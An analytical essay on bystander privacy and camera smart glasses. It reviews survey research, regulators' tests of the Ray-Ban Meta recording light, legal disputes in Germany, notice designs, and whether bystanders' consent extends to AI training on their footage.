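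Google (2013) replied nine days later that wearers had to speak or press a button to take a picture, that the display then lit up where others could see it, and that developers could not switch the display off. It also said it would not approve face recognition apps "at this time". *Privacy Officials Seek Answers on Google Glass* (2013), by the American privacy group EPIC, places that decision after the letter from Congress. The pressure probably helped, although Google said it was applying a policy it had held for years.

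Google said much less about data in its reply. It explained how wearers could delete their own photos and mentioned consent from wearers, but it did not answer the question about how it would use what it collected, which is the question that bears on AI training. It also did not take up the request to test the device. According to Scientific American, Joe Barton, one of the eight members of Congress, called the answers his group received disappointing and wanted the general public to have more choice.

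Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015 and later offered versions to businesses.

### Why Glass failed

People usually blame privacy concerns for the failure of Google Glass, and these certainly contributed. *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (2023) also names cost and harassment in public as reasons for Glass's bad reception, and there are other possible causes.

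One obvious reason Google Glass struggled was its price, since $1,500 was a lot for an unfinished product. Another was that many people could not see the point of it. For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses*, Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno interviewed café customers in Seattle during the first months of the trial. A teacher told them she couldn't think of a reason to use such glasses, and a philosophy student doubted that Glass was good enough to break into the market yet.

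Appearance and manners also mattered. O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*, point to the obvious camera and the way Glass interrupted conversations. People began calling wearers "glassholes" and rejected them along with the device. This explanation is hard to separate from privacy, because the odd look that made wearers seem ridiculous also alerted other people to the camera.

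These causes all affected one product at the same time. Nobody sold a cheap Glass, or a Glass without a camera, so we can't compare versions to see how much each cause contributed. Glass was also a trial for much of its short life, and trials often end. The episode shows that objections to wearable cameras can form quickly, reach legislators and lead to limited concessions, but not that bystanders can stop a product that enough people want to buy.

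### Glasses that look like glasses

Sales in 2025 and 2026 suggest that concern for bystanders can't by itself explain why Google Glass failed. Meta's glasses sell in the millions, and *Mind the Gap* cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that 2.75 million smart glasses would ship in China in a single year, about twice as many as the year before. The new glasses cost a few hundred dollars, play music, and look like ordinary eyewear. They also record people, less visibly than Glass did, so if concern for bystanders had been enough to make Glass fail, they should have failed too.

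But camera glasses can sell well however uncomfortable they make bystanders, because bystanders aren't the ones buying them. Sales may even depend partly on bystanders not noticing when they are being recorded. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos about such devices, quotes one wearer who likes "how sneaky" the Ray-Ban Meta glasses are. His fiancée dislikes him taking pictures with a phone, but she doesn't notice when he uses the glasses.

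*Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019), a study from the years between Glass and the current devices, found that some wearers thought about other people's privacy before they recorded. It also described the norms for camera glasses as still evolving.

As late as 2023, *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality* observed that newer devices had not provoked an outcry like the one over Glass. In 2026, testimony from workers in Nairobi about where the footage went set off a new outcry. People who objected to Glass in 2013 were reacting to a camera they could see on someone's face and worried mainly about the wearer, whereas many of the new critics were worried about the company.

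### Thirty-one people in Seattle cafés

In 2013, Denning and colleagues interviewed café customers about wearable cameras. The interviews, published in 2014, remain unusual because they took place next to a person wearing the device. One researcher sat in a café wearing video glasses fitted with a dummy camera. The other waited, then approached customers and asked increasingly specific questions, from whether they had noticed the glasses to whether they would want the wearer to ask before recording. The team interviewed 31 people over twelve sessions in eight cafés.

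Denning and colleagues coded 16 of the 31 customers as indifferent, 12 as negative and one as positive, though some expressed more than one reaction. Indifferent customers often said that phones and security cameras already recorded them all the time. Ten people thought the glasses were similar to a phone in this respect, and eight thought they were different. Sixteen mentioned that recording with glasses could be subtle.

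Some people who were indifferent to the device still cared about being asked for permission. In all, seventeen people wanted the wearer to ask first, while seven didn't care or preferred not to be asked. The remaining seven gave no answer that the researchers could classify. Many of those seventeen added conditions, such as wanting to be asked only if they were the focus of the recording. Some people thought asking everyone would be impractical, and others felt helpless to enforce their wishes.

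Their reasons varied. A foster parent worried that someone might identify the children in her care, and a social services worker thought of abusive ex-partners searching for victims online. Several people based their reaction on the wearer, including a retired marine biologist who was content as long as the man with the glasses didn't look like a pervert. A dancer and graduate student considered him harmless because he was an individual rather than someone from the government or a large corporation. That distinction no longer works well for glasses with a cloud assistant, because when the wearer asks about a menu, the glasses send the picture to a corporation.

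The numbers are at best a rough guide because Seattle has many technology workers, and the researchers did not approach anyone absorbed in a laptop or a deep conversation and took notes instead of recording. Still, later work also found a mixture of unconcern about the camera and a wish to be asked for permission.

### Friends, strangers and what the glasses do

O'Hagan and colleagues wanted to know whether bystanders object to the sensors or to particular uses of them. In an online survey, they showed 102 people short descriptions and videos of eleven possible uses of future augmented reality (AR) glasses, which overlay digital content on the wearer's view. These included ordinary camera use, making a 3D model of a bystander, identifying them by their face, reading their emotions, measuring their pulse, and removing them from the wearer's view.

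For each activity, respondents chose one of four rules: the glasses could always include them, include them until they objected, exclude them until they agreed, or always exclude them. The paper calls inclusion from the start "opt-in by default", the reverse of how most privacy law uses the term. Respondents chose separately for a close friend, a friend, a familiar stranger, a stranger, and a stranger with accessibility needs.

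Both the activity and the bystander's relationship to the wearer had large effects on people's answers. When a stranger wore the glasses, more than 80 percent wanted to be excluded by default from 3D capture, inferences about their emotions or thoughts, and measurements of their body. When a friend wanted to put a playful filter on their face, nearly 70 percent accepted being included by default. Most people also accepted being blocked out of the wearer's view, whoever the wearer was. Most of these activities use the same camera, so people were evidently judging what happens to the data as well as its capture.

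The survey gives some support for treating disabled wearers more leniently. Respondents' answers about a stranger with accessibility needs differed significantly from those about an ordinary stranger, and three respondents wrote that anyone with such needs should have access to their information. One of the three was happy to share data about her movements with a visually impaired person.

O'Hagan and colleagues also asked how much the glasses should reveal about what they are doing. The options were nothing, a light, a symbol for the type of activity, and a live view of what the glasses were capturing. Without prior consent, nearly half of respondents wanted the live view for the most intrusive activities, and they wanted less if they had consented. When respondents imagined themselves as wearers, they offered about as much information as they would want after consenting, but significantly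 less than they would want if nobody had asked them, which is the normal situation for a stranger in a café. O'Hagan and colleagues conclude that people were as considerate when they imagined themselves as wearers as when they imagined themselves as bystanders, but these results support that only for bystanders who have consented.

These respondents came mostly from online groups about AR and similar technology. Over half lived in the UK, and 80 percent were under 35. Their objections are more notable because one might expect such a group to be unusually relaxed about such technology.

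### What wearers would do to others

*Speculative Privacy Concerns About AR Glasses Data Collection* (Gallardo, Choy and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 people in the US who already used AR, most often in phone games such as Pokémon GO. The researchers asked about 15 types of data that future glasses might collect and five possible uses, and avoided the word "privacy" in their questions. When someone was clearly for or against collecting a type of data, the researchers offered an example pointing the other way. Only four answers changed as a result, so most of these attitudes were fairly firm.

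Seventeen participants were comfortable with the collection of location data, and hardly any were bothered by it. Fewer than three were comfortable with collecting face images or bystanders' voiceprints, the vocal patterns that can identify a speaker. Eighteen had some kind of worry about bystanders' data, and eight suggested that bystanders should be able to consent.

They were less accepting of face recognition. Eight of 17 said they would use it on other people, but only four of 16 would let others use it on them. The sample is tiny, but the finding is useful because the same group answered both questions, so the difference can't simply come from comparing gadget enthusiasts with privacy-minded people. It seems to depend on whether people are using the technology or having it used on them.

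### Six scenes in China

Study 1 of *Mind the Gap*, the largest comparison of wearers and bystanders, surveyed 525 people in mainland China. It recruited 293 bystanders through university mailing lists and 232 current or potential wearers through enthusiast groups, brand communities and forums. Everyone first read an illustrated introduction to camera glasses that explained the recording light.

Participants then imagined six scenes in their assigned role. Three were among people they knew: on a street with travel companions, in a meeting with colleagues and at a private party with friends. The other three were among strangers in a shopping mall, a hospital and a gym. On seven-point scales, bystanders rated how concerned they would be, what they would want to know and what protection they would expect. Wearers rated how reasonable the recording was and what they would be willing to tell people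 or do for them.

On average, wearers found recording reasonable in every scene. Their mean rating was 5.92 for the street and 4.17 for the gym, just above the midpoint. Bystanders were more concerned than wearers overall, with a mean of 5.07 against 4.59. The difference was significant in four scenes and largest at the private party, at 0.79 points. The party result is a little surprising, since one might expect friends to understand each other best. Perhaps wearers assume that friends won't mind, so they don't think to ask.

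Across all six scenes, bystanders and wearers differed significantly on two of the ten items about information and protection. Bystanders wanted more control over sharing than wearers would give them, and they expected wearers to get prior consent more than wearers were willing to. In the gym scene, these gaps widened to 1.04 points for sharing and 0.81 for prior consent, and the groups also differed over what the glasses recorded and for what purpose.

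*Mind the Gap* describes these differences as "structural incompatibilities", which seems too strong, because average concern differed by about half a point and wearers were also more concerned than not. Recruitment may explain part of the gap, since members of smart glasses fan groups probably differ from people on university mailing lists in more than their role. Role probably matters too, given the answers about face recognition in the American interviews, but neither study measures how much.

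About 77 percent of bystanders and 62 percent of wearers said moral responsibility might make wearers behave well, while roughly 40 percent of each group named legal requirements. It is a little worrying that a practice bystanders can seldom detect would depend so much on the wearer's conscience.

### Germany, 2026

Bitkom's *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (2026) reports a representative telephone survey of 1,164 people, in which 76 percent of Germans said they don't want others to record them with smart glasses. The survey ran from mid-May to mid-June, after the reports from Nairobi and before the Hamburg authority published its findings. Answers varied little by sex or age, with 71 percent of people aged 16 to 29 objecting, compared with 79 percent of those 65 and over. Of all respondents, 62 percent would not let someone wearing such glasses into their home, and 82 percent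 thought the glasses should clearly show when they are recording.

Of the 43 percent of respondents who were open to wearing smart glasses, 15 points were people who had already used a pair and 28 were people who would like to. Another figure, the 76 percent who did not want others to record them, brings the total to 119 percent, so at least 19 percent of respondents must be in both groups. They make up at least two in five of those open to wearing the glasses.

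Bitkom opposes blanket bans on smart glasses, so it had no reason to exaggerate the objections. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement on the phone, and the published results do not show how many would still object if the wearer were blind, if they themselves were only in the background, or if software blurred their faces.

### The missing question about training

No published study seems to ask bystanders whether a company may train AI models on footage of them. *Mind the Gap* comes close with an item on "AI use", but that item refers to recognition and analysis. Bystanders and wearers differed significantly across the scenes on two other items, but not on this one. Gallardo and colleagues asked about notifications, health monitoring, social feedback, face filters and mood prediction, and Bitkom asked about recording.

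The closest study design comes from research on chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) gave each participant 30 short scenarios, randomly assembled from seven factors. One factor was the purpose, whose options included training future AI models, personalised advertising and fighting terrorism. Another was whether the person had been asked for consent, only informed, or neither. However, the scenarios involved participants' own conversations, and people who type into a chatbot have at least chosen to use it. A version for bystanders could vary whether the company deletes the café picture after answering or trains on it, whether it blurs faces first, and whether the wearer is a friend.

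Until someone runs that study, the best evidence is indirect. Most of it suggests that people care where footage goes:

- Denning and colleagues cite an earlier study of a camera at a public fountain, which people found less acceptable if it streamed the footage to a remote location.
- One respondent told O'Hagan and colleagues that his concern would change if the footage stayed on the device.
- Of the 12 people whom Gallardo and colleagues asked about storage, 11 wanted their data to stay on the glasses and off remote servers.
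- In China, control over sharing produced one of the two significant gaps between bystanders and wearers.

One participant in the American interviews, however, was happy for a company to use data about people in virtual spaces to improve a product, provided that it did not build a profile of her behaviour. Many people might feel the same about training on footage of blurred crowds. Most bystanders would probably still object if a company trained on recognisable footage of them without asking, but nobody knows how strongly, or how many would mind less if the company removed their faces.

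A regulator who cites the German 76 percent as opposition to AI training goes beyond the survey's questions. It is a bigger stretch for a manufacturer to cite the unconcerned customers in Seattle as evidence of acceptance, because none of the interview questions mentioned a company receiving the footage.

### Do people get used to it?

One of the Seattle interviewees thought people would be "clued in" once the glasses became popular. Objections may fade as people get used to the glasses, in which case current surveys record only temporary unease.

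The data from China don't support that prediction, at least for bystanders. Wearers who were more familiar with camera glasses were less concerned about them, but bystanders' concern was high at every level of familiarity, so the gap between the two groups was wider at higher familiarity. But this is a single survey that compared people at one moment, so it can't show that anyone changed their mind. People who were already less concerned may be more likely to buy the glasses. Familiarity was also self-reported, and only 4.4 percent of the bystanders had ever used a pair. The survey doesn't show how people feel after years of being around camera glasses every day.

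Learning what the devices can do may make people less comfortable with them, unlike getting used to seeing them. By the end of the survey by O'Hagan and colleagues, about 55 percent of respondents were more uncomfortable with everyday AR glasses than at the start. An engineer in Seattle said he would be more bothered if he really researched the privacy issues. Such surveys present a series of alarming possibilities in quick succession, and the effect may wear off in a week. But a company that relies on people getting used to the devices should consider that the public is also learning about human review and face recognition.

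The studies took place in the US, Britain, Germany and China, among other countries, and in all of them many people wanted wearers to tell or ask them. This makes it unlikely that the wish for notice is peculiar to one country, but it doesn't establish a universal norm or show whether people in Chengdu and Hamburg would set the same limits. No two of the studies used the same questionnaire, so a mean of 5.07 on a Chinese scale can't be compared with 76 percent in a German telephone poll. The Chinese sample was also highly educated, with over 80 percent holding a bachelor's degree.

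### What people say and what they do

Depending on the scene, 52 to 80 percent of bystanders in the Chinese survey said they would avoid the camera, 31 to 51 percent would protest without words, and 26 to 51 percent would ask the wearer to stop. Only 10 to 15 percent would put up with the camera, except in the meeting with colleagues, where 35 percent would.

Bystanders seem to react more quietly in real encounters, although the evidence is thin. Chung, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Negotiating Dyadic Interactions through the Lens of Augmented Reality Glasses*, argue that surveys miss subtle changes in people's behaviour when someone wearing AR glasses looks at them. They put ten people into pairs, gave one person in each pair working glasses that placed a filter on the partner's face, and watched them do a task together. The partners adjusted their position or ignored the glasses, and the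 pairs settled into an arrangement without discussing it. However, all ten had agreed to take part, unlike strangers who encounter the glasses in a café.

The only evidence from outside the laboratory is anecdotal. One of the American AR users described friends at a beach who got nervous and asked whether he was recording them. Much of the other evidence comes from wearers. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a review of research on the devices, notes that one study of everyday use relies on wearers' accounts of the people around them and does not measure how many bystanders noticed the recording.

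Bystanders may stay quiet about a camera even when they object to it, so their silence shouldn't outweigh their survey answers. Asking a stranger to take off their glasses is awkward, objecting to a manager in a meeting can be risky, and people can't object to a camera they haven't seen. Denning and colleagues mostly approached customers who had reacted to the mock-up or were likely to have noticed it, yet 11 of the 31 had paid no particular attention to the glasses.

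## Notice: can a bystander tell that a camera is recording?

People can object to a camera only if they know it is there. Notice is whatever tells a bystander that a camera is recording, who is recording and why. On the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, the notice is a small white light on the front of the frame.

Awareness is what the bystander knows, and notice is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In the café, a stranger reading a newspaper may miss the camera's light, while the friend may already know about the camera from an advertisement. Consent is agreement, which is separate from awareness. A guest who sees and understands the light may stay because the food has just arrived, and the waiter has to stay to work. The next section covers whether staying could ever count as valid consent.

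Better notice won't necessarily make people more comfortable. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) points out that people who recognise the glasses may still object to the recording, and some may behave less spontaneously. The Board nevertheless treats transparency as one of the main problems with these devices.

### From seeing a light to having a choice

Notice gives bystanders a choice only if they see the camera's light, know that it means recording, know which company receives the data, know that an AI model may process or be trained on the footage, and still have time to leave or turn away.

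No study has measured all five conditions, so the shares in this table are assumptions that only show how the conditions combine. Each share applies to the people who met the previous condition.

| Step | Assumed share | Left out of 1,000 bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the light | 40% | 400 |
| Knows that it means recording | 70% | 280 |
| Knows which company receives the data | 40% | 112 |
| Knows about the AI use | 50% | 56 |
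| Can still leave or turn away | 50% | 28 |

The result is the product of the five shares:

$$0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.028$$

On these assumptions, fewer than three bystanders in a hundred get a real choice. If everyone who recognises the light also knows about the company and the AI, perhaps because they tend to be well informed in general, 140 of the 1,000 would pass every step. If Meta instead fitted a light that nobody could miss and the other shares stayed the same, only 70 would pass, because the light does not affect the later steps.

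If the light stays off, the first share in the calculation is zero, and so is the product, unless something else alerts the bystander.

### What Hamburg's tests found

Nicolaus reports that the Hamburg data protection authority examined the light on both generations of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses but took apart only the first. According to PPC Land, the investigators found the light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Elsewhere, only people who stood close to the wearer and looked directly at the frame could see it. *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* (Carey, 2026) reports that Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, had already told the German broadcaster ARD that the light was too faint to see reliably in normal daylight.

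Because the camera has a wide-angle lens, it can capture a guest at the edge of the picture who sees the glasses from the side, where the recording light is hard to notice. People sitting behind the wearer can't see the light at all. They are out of the camera's view, but the glasses may still record their voices. The EDPB warns that some glasses can record background conversations that the wearer isn't part of.

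The light also behaves differently depending on what the wearer does. On the first-generation glasses, taking a still photo produces a bright flash of about one second. During video, the first-generation light alternates between dim and bright, while the second-generation light alternates between off and bright. The investigators thought the second pattern was somewhat easier to see because of the stronger contrast. But the newer glasses show no light when the wearer asks the assistant a question.

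For AI use, this is nearly the opposite of what a bystander would need. The bright flash comes on for a photo that stays in the wearer's gallery, which Meta says it does not use to improve its AI. When the wearer asks about the menu, a picture goes to Meta and may later help train a model, but the light is faint or off. A bystander who watches for the light is therefore most likely to miss the pictures that may be used for training. This doesn't seem to be a fault in the test units. *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED. Should Germany's Regulator Reconsider?* (Knake, 2026) found that Meta's own documents describe AI modes in which the camera works while the light is off.

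By the time a bystander notices a one-second flash, the photo has already been taken. With video, they can at least leave to avoid being recorded further. PPC Land notes that in a 2025 case about bodycams at a Swedish transit authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people must receive the essential facts, including who is filming and why, at the moment of collection. A flash may come at about the right moment, but it conveys almost none of those facts.

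The Hamburg authority concluded that the light alone doesn't inform people sufficiently. In a passage quoted by Reuter, it calls on wearers to add something, such as a pictogram or a spoken explanation. Few people seem likely to wear a pictogram in daily life.

As Nicolaus points out, the authority's report does not give the distances and angles at which the investigators looked for the light. The published results therefore don't settle whether a stranger at the next table, perhaps a metre and a half away, counts as close. This weakness in the tests doesn't affect the finding about AI questions, because nobody can see a light that is off at any distance.

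### When the wearer hides the light

All of this assumes an honest wearer. The manufacturers' main safeguard against dishonest wearers, as Irish broadcaster RTÉ describes it, is that the camera is supposed to stop working if someone covers the light. Covering the light also breaks Meta's rules. The Hamburg investigators still defeated the safeguard.

In July 2026, Meta announced that its glasses would stop recording if they detected a covered recording light, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐盟發布智慧眼鏡隱私指引 防堵錄影功能侵害民眾權益* (何, 2026). TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* supports Meta's account of the update. The update is a real improvement, but one successful test can't show that it stops every method of covering the light. 何 found accessories for blocking the light still on sale at Amazon's Indian shop, including one that the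 seller advertised for secret recording in business meetings.

The update deals with people who want to film in secret. It does not help the stranger in the café when the wearer has no bad intentions but the light is too weak or off.

### Are the glasses a disguised camera?

In Germany, whether shops can sell the glasses may depend on how visible the light is. Section 8 of the TDDDG, the country's data protection act for telecommunications and digital services, bans devices that look like everyday objects and are both suitable and intended for secretly recording sound or images. The Federal Network Agency enforces the ban, and in 2017, according to Reuter, it used this power to take a smart doll called Cayla off the market as surveillance equipment.

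HateAid, a Berlin organisation that supports victims of digital violence, thinks the same law covers Meta's glasses. Its *Big Brother auf der Nase* (2026), a press release of 12 August, announces a criminal complaint to the cybercrime unit of the Frankfurt prosecutors. The complaint names the managers of Meta's Irish device company, Ray-Ban and Oakley, as well as four retail chains, including the optician Fielmann and the electronics chain MediaMarkt. A conviction could bring a fine or up to two years in prison, and the state could confiscate the profits. HateAid stresses that the presumption of innocence applies.

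The complaint focuses on one model, the second-generation Wayfarer. According to Notebookcheck, this is because Meta based it on one of the best-selling sunglasses ever made, and HateAid argues that people can hardly tell it from the version without a camera. HateAid wants a sales ban on the current glasses. It would accept camera glasses that people can recognise as such, for instance by a coloured mark around the camera, as long as wearers can't tamper with the marking.

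The Federal Network Agency sees no grounds for a ban because it believes bystanders can tell when someone is recording. It told the news outlet Correctiv that its staff had inspected several Ray-Ban Meta models at various distances and in different light. The agency said an uninvolved person could clearly tell from up to five metres away that the wearer was recording (Nicolaus 2026, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*). It did not let Correctiv see the inspection records and does not plan to publish them.

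Fuchs said he could follow the agency's decision "in the abstract" but could also have imagined a different result. That is a mild response, given that his own staff found the light hard to see. The two authorities apply different laws, so the glasses could be legal to sell even if the light falls short of what data protection law requires.

They also disagree about the facts, and Hamburg has the better evidence. Its report omits the distances but describes how the light behaves in each mode and where it fails, while the agency has offered only a conclusion. Officials inspecting the glasses also know there is a light and where to look for it, unlike a typical bystander. Hamburg's investigators knew this too, so their failure to see the light outdoors is stronger evidence that bystanders would miss it.

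The word "intended" probably gives Meta its best defence. A company that fits a light, forbids wearers to cover it and issues an update against those who do can plausibly say that it does not intend secret recording, even if some buyers do. HateAid can answer that Meta chose to put the camera in a frame that looks like ordinary sunglasses. Nicolaus mentions two documented cases in which people allegedly used smart glasses to film women secretly, one by the Alster in Hamburg and one at the Oktoberfest in Munich.

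The agency's position is weakest on the AI modes. If the glasses are legal only because of the light, the agency needs a separate reason to allow modes in which the camera works without it. When Knake asked about these functions, the agency said it could not currently share an assessment. It might argue, as Bitkom does, that a picture taken to answer a question is not a recording. That is reasonable if the picture is deleted after the answer, but much less so if a company keeps it and uses it for training.

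Nicolaus (2026), in *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche*, reports that federal politicians criticised the agency in September and called for bans. According to Bergt, the federation of German consumer organisations has sued the company that sells the Ray-Ban glasses over notices in its online shop and has begun proceedings against Meta. But even if the agency's view prevailed completely, that would settle little about AI, because a light that everyone can see from five metres meets only the first of the five conditions.

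### What ordinary people recognise

Neither authority seems to have tested the glasses with people who didn't know what to look for. A survey by the organisation behind the criminal complaint, which is campaigning for a sales ban, comes closer to such a test. In the survey, 61 percent did not recognise the signal, and 65 percent could not confidently tell the glasses from ordinary ones. Such figures depend heavily on whether people see a photograph, a video clip or a wearer across the table, and on whether the survey separates failing to notice a light from not knowing what it means. The survey is a reason to doubt that most people recognise the glasses, but the 61 percent can't simply replace the assumed shares in the calculation.

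In the Chinese survey in *Mind the Gap*, only 41.3 percent of bystanders and 35.3 percent of wearers considered the light sufficient, according to virtual.reality.news. The survey's introduction had told respondents about the light, so they knew more about it than most people in a café would, yet most still did not consider it sufficient. Wearers were less convinced than bystanders, even though they might be expected to defend their own device. With groups of this size, however, the six-point difference could easily be chance.

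Researchers could run a better experiment simply by seating people in a café, having someone at the next table record a video and ask the assistant a few questions, and then asking the guests what they had noticed. The interviews in Seattle cafés during the Google Glass trial came close, but they involved a far more conspicuous device.

### Other ways to warn people

Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), wants companies to make recording obvious through bright lights, sounds, voice cues, phone notifications or distinctive designs. The Board expects companies to solve this themselves rather than rely on wearers, whereas the Hamburg authority also asks wearers to take extra steps. Rijo (2026) notes in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* that the Board's statement is not binding and names no manufacturer. All of the Board's proposals have drawbacks,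 which affect different people.

The smallest change would be a brighter light. Nicolaus reports that Meta already enlarged the light once, after the Irish data protection authority criticised the one on the 2021 model. Hamburg tested the later models and still found them inadequate. A much brighter light would use more battery power and might dazzle people facing the wearer, and people behind the wearer still wouldn't see it.

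Sound can alert bystanders who are blind or looking elsewhere. The Board's examples include a shutter sound, which people would probably recognize from phones and cameras. But it would be no use to deaf people and of little use in a loud café. Repeating the sound throughout a long video would also annoy people within earshot, including those the camera can't see.

Unlike the other signals, a spoken command comes before the capture and can reveal its purpose. A stranger who hears "what is this dish?" learns more about what is going on than they could from any light. Many wearers already use spoken commands, but requiring them would take away some of the wearers' own privacy. A blind guest would have to ask aloud whether a friend had arrived, and people who can't speak would need another method.

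Phone notifications could in principle meet all the conditions about knowledge. The glasses would send a Bluetooth signal when recording starts, and nearby phones would display a message, which could name the company, state whether it trains on the footage and link to a form for objecting. This is the only proposal that would tell the stranger about AI training without a conversation. But it would require phone makers to cooperate, and it would leave out the child, who has no phone. Bluetooth passes through walls, so the neighbours upstairs might get a warning even though they aren't at the lunch. In a crowded station, people would soon switch the messages off. Glasses that send a signal to every nearby phone are also easier to track, which is presumably why Talus asks for "privacy-friendly" notifications.

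Distinctive frames give bystanders the earliest notice, because a guest who recognises camera glasses from the door can choose another table before any recording has begun. But the frames can't show when the camera is on, so bystanders would have to assume that any wearer might be recording. Manufacturers would lose some sales, since many buyers want glasses that look normal, and the ridicule of Google Glass wearers suggests that those buyers have good reason. Standing out would be a greater burden for disabled wearers, who can't always leave the glasses at home, though the burden may be smaller for blind people who already carry a white cane or have a guide dog.

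Bystanders can also try to detect camera glasses with an app. These apps scan for Bluetooth signals and alert the user when one seems to come from a company that makes camera glasses. They do not need the manufacturer's cooperation, but they shift the work onto people who never bought the device. They can detect that glasses are nearby but not whether anyone is recording, and they may mistake a headset from the same company for glasses. A false alarm could lead someone to confront a person wearing ordinary glasses.

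Continuous capture would weaken most of these signals. People soon stop noticing a light or sound that runs all day, and they learn no more from it than from a distinctive frame. Spoken commands would disappear because the glasses would record without them.

Some authorities have begun to restrict where people may use the glasses. According to 何, Oslo has banned recording glasses in schools, Norway's government plans to ask parliament for a temporary ban in certain public places, and Hamburg has proposed a ban covering public transport and swimming pools. If wearers comply, bystanders in those places don't have to notice or understand anything. But blind passengers may need the glasses most on public transport. A ban there would need an exception for them, and other passengers would again have to work out whether those glasses were recording.

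## Consent: what makes it valid and which designs try to obtain it

Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise need another justification. Its validity depends on what the person knew and whether they could have said no. If a bystander sees the recording light, knows which company receives the footage and has time to leave, they have received notice but haven't agreed to anything.

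### Five conditions

Consent is valid if it is:

- informed, so the person knows who gets the footage and what they will do with it;
- given beforehand, so the yes comes before the capture or use that it permits;
- specific, so that permission for one purpose doesn't stretch to another;
- free, so the person could refuse without paying a serious price;
- revocable, so the person can change their mind and the footage then goes out of use.

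Privacy experts designing consent for AR glasses reached similar requirements. In *Designing Effective Consent Mechanisms for Spontaneous Interactions in Augmented Reality*, Windl, Laboda and Mayer (2025) asked eleven experts to sketch ways of agreeing to data collection during interactions that last a few seconds. In some sketches, the glasses asked for informed consent before using any data, and two experts stressed that people must be able to withdraw a lasting permission easily. But the researchers told the experts to disregard bystanders, so the results concern people who chose the device. EU data protection law sets similar conditions, with its own legal tests.

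People can tolerate being recorded without consenting to it. In the Chinese survey in *Mind the Gap*, about a third of bystanders said they would tolerate being recorded in a meeting with colleagues, but some may have answered that way because they felt they couldn't object to their boss.

Failing to object isn't consent either, although some laws let companies proceed unless someone objects. According to the Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law*, California lets companies sell or share a consumer's data until the consumer tells them to stop. This opt-out rule may be defensible for shops and their customers, who at least know they are dealing with each other, but the stranger in the café doesn't know there is anything to object to.

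Consent can be implied, since people often agree without words. A friend who leans in and smiles at a raised phone has agreed to the photo, because the gesture would make little sense otherwise. Finishing lunch near someone in camera glasses doesn't express agreement, because a person who hates being recorded could reasonably do the same.

Capture without consent isn't always wrong. When a wearer asks a single question about a menu, the capture may do too little harm to bystanders to need their consent. A company that relies on this argument should make it openly and not claim that the people in the picture agreed.

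### Four people at lunch

If a wearer asks a friend, "Okay if I take a picture?" and the friend says "Fine," the friend has validly consented to a photo that stays in the wearer's gallery. But if the wearer then asks Meta's AI assistant to suggest a caption, the picture goes to Meta, where contractors may look at it and a model may train on it. The friend hasn't agreed to any of this, and quite possibly the wearer didn't know about it.

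To give informed consent, a friend photographed by a wearable camera needs to know only the facts that might change their answer: a company keeps the picture, strangers may view it, the company may use it to train a model, and nobody can easily undo the training. They don't need to understand how machine learning works. Many friends would probably still agree, but the company doesn't have their consent until they do.

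A stranger who sees the recording light on someone's smart glasses and stays knows at most that someone is recording. A café could tell people more with a sign at the door warning that guests' glasses may send footage to companies that use it for AI training. Someone who read the sign and came in anyway would know roughly what to expect and could easily have eaten elsewhere. In a café that advertised itself as a place to try out smart glasses, that might pass for implied consent. The same sign would not establish consent at the only pharmacy in town, because customers couldn't easily go elsewhere. An ordinary café owner would also struggle to write the sign, since guests bring different brands of glasses with different rules for footage.

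The waiter is not fully free to refuse, because leaving the room would mean abandoning the job and the person wearing the glasses decides the tip. Workers can still consent if they can refuse without consequences, for instance if the wearer offers to take the glasses off and the manager supports staff who accept. Otherwise, a waiter who says "no problem" is mostly being polite.

When a wearable camera records a child at the next table, the child can't consent. Only the child's own parent can give permission on the child's behalf, so the wearer would have to walk over and ask the parent, who is presumably sitting there too. Even if the parent agrees, the child may object ten years later that a model was trained on the picture, and a decision about training is much harder to reverse than one about a photo in an album.

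### Can the wearer agree for everyone else?

One adult can consent for another only with authority to do so, such as guardianship or an express request ("post whichever one you like"). Buying camera glasses doesn't give the wearer that authority. The wearer can help by asking a friend for consent and reporting the answer, but the answer has to come from the friend.

Meta's public statements don't address bystander consent. Gizmodo's *Can Smart Glasses Ever Be Privacy Friendly* quotes a company spokesperson who said that people review AI content to improve the product and that Meta gets "clear user consent" for this, meaning consent from the wearer. Because Meta's training in Europe is opt-out, it is doubtful whether even the wearer has consented to it. A wearer who had read and accepted every term would still have consented only for themselves, not for the bystanders they recorded.

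Some protective software also treats the wearer's behavior as a substitute for the bystander's consent. BystandAR, a research system, uses the wearer's gaze and voice to guess who is taking part in a conversation, and hides everyone else's face. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025), in *BLINDSPOT*, object that a wearer who asks a passer-by for directions will look at that person, so the system would leave the face visible although the passer-by never agreed. Gaze shows whom the wearer is interested in, but not whether that person has given permission.

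Wearers don't necessarily want this responsibility. *In Focus, Out of Privacy*, a diary study with 15 participants by Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues, found that wearers considered the existing indicators ineffective and felt emotionally burdened with protecting the people around them.

### Does a yes to the camera cover training?

Consent to being recorded doesn't cover AI training unless the person knew about the training and agreed to it. Capture, an answer from the assistant, human review and training involve different recipients and risks, so someone can reasonably accept one and refuse another. A friend at lunch with the wearer might be happy for the glasses to translate the menu but not for a contractor to see the two of them eating. After their interviews, Windl and colleagues made a related distinction, revising their scheme to separate the handling of new data from the reuse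 of data a device gathered earlier.

Asking separately about translation and training also helps the company, because a bystander who dislikes training can still accept the translation.

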